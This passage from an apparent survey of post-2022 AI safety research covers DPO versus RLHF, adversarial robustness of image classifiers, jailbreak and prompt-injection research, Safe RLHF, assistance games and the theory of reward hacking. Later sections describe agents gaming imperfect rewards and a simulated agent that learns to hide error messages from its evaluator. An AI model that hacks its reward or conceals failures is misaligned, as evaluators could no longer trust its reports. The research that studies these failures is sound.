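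In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed a variant called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), IPO also drops the assumption that each answer has its own score. The practical evidence for over-fitting is mixed. Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr ranked every training pair correctly after one pass through the data, yet the best version came from three passes. However, longer DPO training hurt performance when the model had first been trained to imitate conversations for more than one pass.

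DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely. Log-ratios of −4 for the preferred answer and −7 for the rejected one give the same margin and loss as +2 and −1, but in the first case the model is about 55 times less likely than the reference model to write the preferred answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some that nobody compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) cites two papers on such failures, one of which, *Smaug*, proposes a corrected version of DPO.

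Xu and colleagues illustrated the problem with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third, and people prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability falls to zero, even if the first falls to 10% and the third rises to 90%. The RLHF solution keeps the third answer at zero because it multiplies that answer's original probability, which is zero. The example is extreme, since real language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. But in a small simulation, the probability of an answer missing from the comparisons rose from 11% to 23% under DPO.

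This is consistent with the Stanford derivation. The two methods have the same solution if the comparisons determine the reward of every answer, but real datasets cover only a few answers to each prompt. PPO generates new answers during training and applies the penalty to those too.

The same team then compared the methods on larger models. The last row of this table comes from the 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues.

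| Test | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to risky questions (7 billion parameters) | 41.6% | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Competition programming problems solved (34 billion) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Average over 11 benchmarks, using UltraFeedback (13 billion) | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

DPO's safety result depended heavily on how the team prepared the model and data. When the team first trained the model on safe answers and removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, DPO's safety rate reached 95.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers raised it to 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. Those rounds also required a reward model and new answers, which eliminated much of DPO's saving.

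In the programming test, the model trained with PPO learned from the results of running its own programs, while the model trained with DPO learned from existing correct and incorrect programs and ended up writing meaningless code. The test therefore compares two kinds of training data as well as two algorithms.

Ivison and colleagues trained PPO and DPO on the same labelled data and found a much smaller difference. Over five datasets, PPO beat DPO by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. PPO led by 2.3 points on safety, but that lead came from one dataset of votes by visitors to a chatbot website. On the other four, DPO was ahead on safety by about 0.2 points. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method, as average scores with DPO alone ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

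### Where DPO stood by 2026

Among DPO's many variants, ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model, which halves the memory for weights again, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. In 2024 Ivison and colleagues wrote that comparisons had mostly found the variants about equally good. Theorists are still studying when DPO and RLHF perform differently, as in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025).

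For mathematics and programming, many developers now use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model if the answer or code passes. DeepSeek relied heavily on this for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The approach needs neither human comparisons nor a trained reward model, which removes part of DPO's cost advantage, although the model must still write many answers during training. It is less useful when no program can check the result, such as when judging whether a refusal was reasonable.

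DPO remains in use. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still recommends it for its simplicity and stable training. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applied it to a tool-using agent with 30 billion parameters, using only 1,150 preference pairs. Each pair contained two different moves from the same point in a task, ranked by a checkable outcome. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online versions of DPO that keep producing new pairs during training.

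The data are still improving too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measured how much DPO raised a model's average score over four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. UltraFeedback's original pairs raised it by 0.037, while pairs chosen by the best of several other methods raised it by 0.137. Much of that gain came from a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The pairs that worked best for DPO were far worse than the original ones for training a reward model, so data that suit DPO may not suit RLHF.

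### Safety research or better chatbots

DPO trains a model toward whichever answers are marked as preferred in its data. Someone who swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset could use it to train a model toward harm. Whether DPO work serves safety therefore depends on the data and the tests, and much of the early work aimed at a more helpful chatbot. Rafailov and colleagues mentioned safety as a motive but tested for positive tone, summary quality and general helpfulness. None of UltraFeedback's four ratings is for harmlessness, and Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered safety. When asked for a scam text message, their model Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

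The effects on safety varied accordingly. Ivison and colleagues reported in 2023 that 64.0% of Zephyr's answers were toxic on a test designed to provoke hateful text. DPO on the preference dataset used for Zephyr reduced the rate for their own 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 0.5%. The two models had different base models and earlier training, which probably explains much of the gap. DPO on the chatbot website's votes lowered a safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. The team suggested that the voters generally preferred more toxic answers.

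All of this work counts as language-model alignment in the usual sense, since it makes models behave more as users intend. Under a stricter definition, a study would count as safety research only if it measured harm or dishonesty, or examined how preference training fails. The work by Xu and colleagues on risky questions meets that definition, but Zephyr is general model improvement. A paper count that treats all alignment training as safety research will include many general improvement projects.

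### Method, weights and data

DPO can't be the main reason that universities could study preference training, because it requires preference comparisons and a model whose parameters and output probabilities researchers can access. The Stanford team had both before LLaMA became relevant to its work. It used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, along with human judgments that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. Zephyr relied on Mistral's weights and GPT-4's ratings, neither of which a university could have produced cheaply.

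Academics could also do alignment research without DPO. UltraFeedback and both 2024 comparisons trained open models with PPO, but their teams had unusual resources. Google's research programme supplied chips for the comparison by the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. For a doctoral student with a few GPUs and no experience of reinforcement learning, an experiment was probably practical only with DPO. DPO seems to have brought more people into a field that open weights and data had already made possible.

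DPO also spread from a university to industry, whereas the models, the early preference data and RLHF had come from companies. Within a year of the Stanford paper, Mistral AI had used DPO to train Mixtral-Instruct, one of the leading open-weight chatbots of the time.

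## Image robustness and distribution shift after 2022

By the time many of their colleagues turned to language models, researchers defending image classifiers had made real progress against small changes to an image's pixels but hadn't solved the problem, according to published scores on shared tests. On distribution shift, by contrast, large models trained on web data did better than most methods designed to handle it.

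### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within a set bound. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

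minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)].

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* a network with parameters θ, *L* the loss and δ the attacker's change. The set *S* contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the loss on a picture of a horse is 0.1 but the worst permitted change raises it to 2.5, adversarial training uses 2.5 as the loss for that picture.

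Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so the training program searches for one that raises the loss. It starts from a random change and calculates which direction would raise the loss for each pixel value. It then moves every value by 2/255 in that direction and pulls back any that pass the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues made ten of these adjustments per image, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 method made only one adjustment.

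### Certified robustness

A network that withstands one adversarial attack may still fail against a stronger one. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the network's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for a procedure that classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

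The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier picks the leading class with probability *p*ₐ and the runner-up with probability *p*ᵦ. The final answer is then safe from any change smaller than the certified radius

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ)].

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

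With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two positions on the standard normal curve are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel value by about 80 steps out of 255, or a hundred values by about 8 steps each.

The proof considers an attacker who moves the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Many classifiers could give the leading class for 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that the move does the most damage to a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. For that classifier, the leading class drops from 90% to about 74% of the copies when the image has moved by 0.16, and reaches 50% only at 0.32. Every other classifier that starts at 90% does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities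 alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and correct on 67% without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because a program has to estimate the probabilities from samples. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes later work that enlarged the radii by adding adversarial training, along with several negative results about smoothing.

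Certificates of this kind also don't cover the bound in the best-known benchmark, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, three per pixel. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, over five times the radius in the worked case.

### The record on CIFAR-10

That benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, horses and ships. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each defence with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks, and reports how many of the pictures the defence still labels correctly. The table lists the best defence published each year at the 8/255 bound.

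| Published | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by less than 8 between 2020 and 2024. As of April 2026, the leaderboard had no entries dated 2025 or 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes, the RobustBench record is 42.66%, from a 2023 paper.

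The lack of new leaderboard entries after 2024 is weak evidence that researchers had left for language models. Progress had already stalled in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have drawn many of them away, and it resumed in 2023, when researchers trained on 50 million synthetic images from better image generators. The 2024 record holder used 300 million. The computing needed to train at this scale may therefore explain part of the gap. The upkeep of the leaderboard may also explain part of it, since the maintainers could have added fewer entries.

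A fixed set of attacks can also overstate the robustness of a defence that happens to block them. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and ranks each defence by its lowest known score. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by nearly five points, but its score fell to 64.20% when testers added attack images made for the model it was built on. In 2024 the MeanSparse defence scored 75.28% at first, but an adaptive test lowered its score to 73.10%, behind Bartoldson's model. Four earlier defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at leading conferences, classified less than 2% of images correctly even under the standard attacks.

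In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing a defence. They recommended that anyone who proposes a defence routinely test it with adaptive attacks and try seriously to break it.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, wanted to know why such a small problem had resisted ten years of work. They suspected a lack of scale, and trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. For perfect synthetic data, the main one is

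loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but leave *E* unchanged.

The formulas implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training data, so the team trained a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. A bigger training run then set the 73.71% record.

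They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, no matter how much computing power was used. Even reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is roughly 24 million times the computing needed to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens. A forecast this far beyond the data is unreliable, but even if the estimate were too high by a factor of a thousand, human-level accuracy would still be far out of reach.

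Training the record model took more than 10²¹ calculations. Eight A100 chips running at 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed would need about 12 days to do 10²¹ calculations. Competing for this record had become expensive, although an ordinary image classifier is cheap to train, and the cost may have put off some university groups.

To see where the limit came from, the team asked three people to label the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best model. Assuming those people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would have been 85.31%.

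The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The pictures were made to fool a network rather than a person, so the human score doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. Even so, the study's result contrasts with the 2019 paper *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which called the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large" and noted that attacks could reduce accurate models to guessing. By 2024 the gap on this one test was about 17 points, and a fault in the test caused some of the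 model's errors.

### Distribution shift and large pretrained models

The pneumonia study with its Indiana X-rays was one example of a general problem, and researchers built shared tests for that problem too. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues presented in 2021, collects shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or animal photographs from cameras in new places. Models trained in the ordinary way did clearly worse after the shift, and methods designed to help didn't close the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already used DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several kinds of data and are then tested on a new kind, to compare such methods with ordinary training. When they tuned every method with the same care, ordinary training did about as well as the others.

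OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, brought larger gains in robustness. It learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples on the web. On photographs of everyday objects it was about as accurate as a standard classifier, but it lost much less accuracy when the test changed to sketches or unusual views. It did this without a special method for handling distribution shift, so researchers could reasonably conclude that a broader training set helped more than such methods did.

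Scale helped less against adversarial attacks than against distribution shift. Bartoldson estimated that more data and larger networks would improve adversarial robustness only slowly. The difference makes sense, because a web-sized dataset contains many sketches and odd camera angles, while an attacker searches for whatever input the network handles worst.

CLIP was a large practical improvement for people who needed a classifier that copes with sketches. It revealed less about how a model handles distribution shift to a kind of picture it has never seen, because sketches were probably in its training data. Generative models have made this harder to study. As Rando and colleagues point out, developers rarely publish what such a model trained on, and similar or identical material may appear many times in the data, so researchers can no longer set aside a clean test set from the same source.

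Distribution shift is still a practical problem for people who use narrower systems. A hospital that buys a new scanner or treats a different mix of patients has to find out whether its model works under those conditions, and images from the web contain little that would help.

### What researchers still publish

Nicholas Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the full list at over 1,000 papers. Updates to the list stopped in September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The list therefore grew by an average of at most about 2,200 papers a year between the two dates.

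A group at Waseda University continues Carlini's list with a classifier trained on his entries. The group found 2,806 more papers between September 15, 2025, and September 1, 2026, including 226 from August 2026. The rate seems to have gone up, though the two lists select papers differently, and the new one includes any paper the classifier scores at 40% or higher. Most of these papers are preprints when added, so the total doesn't show how many were accepted at conferences.

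The list includes both image research and attacks on language models, without separate totals. Among the 21 August papers that scored at least 96%, several concern traffic signs, aerial photographs, malware or financial fraud, and the only language models named in the titles also process images. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned document collections become common among lower-scoring papers. The classifier scores papers by their resemblance to Carlini's entries, so the ranking favours older subjects. Even so, the list suggests that researchers did not abandon image robustness. Its share of safety research has fallen partly because some newer counts no longer include it.

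Many of the continuing projects concern particular applications. The August papers include a more robust object detector for self-driving cars, an attack on the calibration of autonomous vehicles, and a method for altering chest X-rays. The Waseda group keeps another list, on the security of cars, drones and robots, that goes back to 2013. In these settings, a misread image can hurt someone directly. Work on image robustness here also overlaps with newer research on language models. One August paper studies robots controlled by a model that reads both images and text, which attackers target with instructions written on a piece of paper.

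### Harder problems

The lack of a solution for images would matter less if researchers could carry their methods over to language models, but Rando and colleagues doubt that they can. They compare six areas of research, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the removal of dangerous knowledge, and argue that each has become harder to define, solve or evaluate, and usually all three.

They argue first that success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, which only has to cause a wrong label with a small change to the image. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition, and almost any text counts as a permitted input. Someone could ask a model to repeat a harmful sentence and claim a success, although that reveals nothing new about the model's weaknesses. Attackers may also be allowed to retrain the model. Image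 researchers would not have accepted this, because an attacker could have made the classifier useless by training it to give wrong labels.

The problem of removing information from a model became less well defined when researchers turned to language models. At first, they wanted a model that behaved as if it had never trained on a particular example. They could achieve this exactly, and check it by training a second model without the example. For language models, the aim is to remove a subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. There is no agreed line between the two, and training a second model for comparison can be very expensive.

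The problems are harder to solve partly because text comes in separate tokens. A program can change a pixel value slightly and measure the effect, but it can't move a word slightly toward another word. Gradients still help, as the 2023 attack on Vicuna from Kolter's group showed, but Rando and colleagues say that people now find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. Programs found the stronger attacks on image classifiers. Defense is also harder, because neither adversarial training nor a certificate has a clear meaning without a bound on what the attacker may do.

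The language models that judge answers are unreliable, which makes evaluations less accurate. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure how helpful a defended model remains.

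Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. One is that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to real security problems, so slower progress is no cause for alarm. Another is that jailbreaks could be easier to stop, because a classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole but never to a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb in any context. They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack, to which they reply that average resistance may have improved while the worst case has barely changed.

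Rando and colleagues' argument is weaker for prompt injection, where the aim of an attack can be concrete, such as making an agent send an email, and a program can check whether it did. They concede this, though they think realistic tests of agents are expensive to build. Their contrast with images is also somewhat overstated. The 8/255 bound was mathematically precise, but it was meant to allow only changes that preserve a picture's meaning, and Bartoldson's 727 invalid pictures show that it sometimes fails to do so. Researchers were still able to work productively with that flawed definition for years. They could choose similarly artificial limits for language models, such as allowing attackers only a prefix of fixed length, and Rando and colleagues favour more work on narrow problems of this kind.

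Few image defences carried over to language models intact, but researchers kept the rule that a defence must be tested against attackers who adapt to it. Language-model research needs this rule because the original evaluations of some of its defences overestimated their robustness. The rule is harder to follow when testing a company's chatbot, because outsiders can't design an attack for filters they can't see.

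## Reward learning and safe reinforcement learning after 2022

One of the methods used by reinforcement learning researchers became a standard step in making chatbots, unlike the defences developed for image classifiers. Before 2022, these researchers had three main responses to the risk of a badly written reward. An agent could infer the reward from a person's behaviour, learn it from people's comparisons, or pursue a written reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit.

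### Inferring what a person wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two problems with using this to give a robot its goals. A robot that watched people make their morning coffee and adopted the reward it inferred would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because she won't stop to show it where the spare supplies are.

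The Berkeley team therefore described the problem as a game in which a person and a robot earn the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows, which gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it. Such games later became known as assistance games.

In one of the team's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each instead, her items would be worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each,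 worth 50.

These games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single decision-maker could plan for both players by tracking only the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ, but the number of options to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed an exponential factor from the calculation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the games researchers solved over the next few years were still tiny.

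### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described its method as a version of this game in which the person can only state preferences. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict a reward that fitted these choices, while the agent trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips to compare.

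With 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which there was no obvious way to write a reward. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. An Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. A university could easily have afforded one, although the whole team worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

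Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. Direct preference optimization, a later method, normally learns from a fixed list of comparisons, which takes fewer resources but loses the protection of ongoing feedback.

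### Reward under a limit

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes its tasks, in which a point, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles such as vases. The 2016 problem list had also proposed a room full of vases, as a test for side effects, but the agent in that test had to learn to avoid the vases without being told to. In Safety Gym, each collision adds to a cost that the agent can measure.

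A policy, π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions. If *R*(π) is its average total reward and *C*(π) its average total cost, the aim is to

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the limit. The most common method turns the limit into a price by combining both quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

*R*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*).

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, in units of reward, and is never negative. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise the Lagrangian and changing the price according to

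new λ = max(0, λ + η × (*C*(π) − *d*)),

where η is a step size. *ActSafe* (2024) follows the 2019 benchmark in setting the limit for Safety Gym at 25. If an agent's cost is 40 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, for example from 1.00 to 1.15. Consider a shortcut that earns 6 more reward but adds 5.5 to the cost. It was worth 0.5 at the old price, but is worth about −0.3 at the new one, so the agent now does better to avoid it.

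The Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for exceeding the cost limit, reacts late because it accumulates past violations. With a limit of 25, ten updates at a cost of 40 raise λ by 1.5, and bringing it back down takes 30 updates at a cost of 20. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that this delay makes agents overshoot the limit during training. They added terms that respond to the current violation and to how quickly the cost is changing, and got the best results on Safety Gym at that time. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they would matter for a robot that learns in a real building.

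### The same constraint in a chatbot

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University used this method to train a language model. They wanted to separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which ordinary RLHF combines. In ordinary RLHF, someone comparing a detailed answer about how to become a serial killer with a refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues instead had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. People agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

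The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learned to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero, so zero is a natural limit for the average cost. Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward while λ rose and fell with the average cost, as it does when training a simulated car.

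Dai and colleagues started from a copy of Stanford's Alpaca and repeated the process three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers. The share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points above the starting model for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with those leads would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

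For comparison, the team trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. In GPT-4's evaluation, even the moderate weights did worse than an adjustable λ.

Dai and colleagues wanted to keep every answer under the limit, but found that hard to enforce and limited the average instead. A model can therefore meet an average limit of zero with nine answers that score −1 and one very harmful answer that scores +8. The attack prompts in the final test came from attacks on earlier versions, so the 2.45% doesn't measure how well the finished model would withstand attacks aimed at it.

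*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images. Under its guidelines, annotators give a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0 and reserve high scores for answers that explain the danger or try to reduce it. Training on these ratings would reward a model for doing more than refusing.

### Theory turned on RLHF

The theoretical work needed no language model and little computing. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Skalse, Howe and colleagues published *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which gave what they called the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compared the true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that an agent trains on. The two are hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

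"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen looks safe, because it treats some different outcomes as equal but never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

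The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

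The paper concluded that a reward learned from people, as in RLHF, is almost certainly hackable, so it isn't safe to optimise without restraint, and that developers should check the resulting policy before using it. It named constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative. RLHF does restrain optimisation somewhat by penalising movement away from the reference model, but the theorem doesn't determine how strong that penalty should be.

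Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a proxy reward for dishwashing as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, even though no dishwashing robot will discover that policy. Meeting the definition also shows only that hacking is possible. They wrote that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

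*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the weaknesses of RLHF more broadly. Of its 32 authors, 29 listed university affiliations. They included Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had co-written the 2016 paper on cooperative games, and David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who had co-written the paper on hackable rewards. Several researchers who had studied reward learning for robots and abstract agents were therefore writing about language models within a year of ChatGPT's release.

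In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined a weakness that the review had discussed briefly. An evaluator who sees only part of what a system did has to guess the rest, and the system learns from those guesses. For example, when ChatGPT reads web pages to answer a question, users rate the answer without having seen the pages.

The team's main theorem follows from a short piece of accounting. Let *J* be the reward that a policy really earns on average, and *J*ₒ the reward that it appears to earn. Then

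*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻,

where *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the result and *E*⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. RLHF favours the policy with the highest *J*ₒ. If that policy really earns less than the best policy but appears to earn more, then *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger for it. Either *E*⁺ has risen, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or *E*⁻ has fallen, which they call overjustification, or both. Overjustification means paying too much to make a good impression. A doctoral student does it by spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of finished work, with no time left to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and the team argues that it also applies to direct preference optimization.

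In a small simulation, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the agent skipped a package or concealed a failure. If she thinks concealment is unlikely, she prefers the empty log to a visible error, and the agent learns to hide errors. The agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion the theory predicted. In a second simulation, of agents that print unnecessarily long logs, the prediction failed in four cases.

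Lang and colleagues then gave the learning program a correct account of what the evaluator believed. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF failed. However, the evaluator was simulated, and nobody has such an exact account of a real person's beliefs. The team cites two other 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that real language models learn this kind of deception.

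### Work that stayed with robots

The Peking group that trained a chatbot under a safety constraint in Safe RLHF also worked on simulated robots. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt OpenAI's benchmark, which relied on a software package not updated since 2021. They added a racing car, a many-legged "ant", robotic hands, tasks that agents solve from camera images, and tasks for several agents. They also released code for 16 algorithms and analysed them across 54 environments. The two papers came out in October 2023 and share at least four authors.

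Other groups still use these tasks. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tests a new method on button-pressing and box-pushing tasks in Safety Gym, and on simulated robots that must stay below a speed limit. The tasks are close to those of 2019, so researchers can compare new methods with old ones, but success on them may be less and less useful for predicting how well a method will handle the harder problems of real robots.

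Learning from comparisons also continued outside language models. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips per jump, using 300 comparisons. A reward that depends only on the robot's present position can't count rotations, so the method used a network that takes earlier movements into account. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) is about flying robots. Papers like these don't show whether there is more or less of this work than before.

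### Assistance games with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

By 2025 Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who had written the 2016 paper with two colleagues, were presenting assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. For *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), all at Berkeley, built a Minecraft-style game in which an assistant tries to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. Previous studies had allowed fewer than 20 possible goals, while this game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

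The team first tried PPO, the algorithm commonly used for RLHF. Because the assistant couldn't see the plan, most of its early blocks were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which blocks the person wants and what the person will do next, and a planning program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose a move. The table gives results with a simulated person.

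| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
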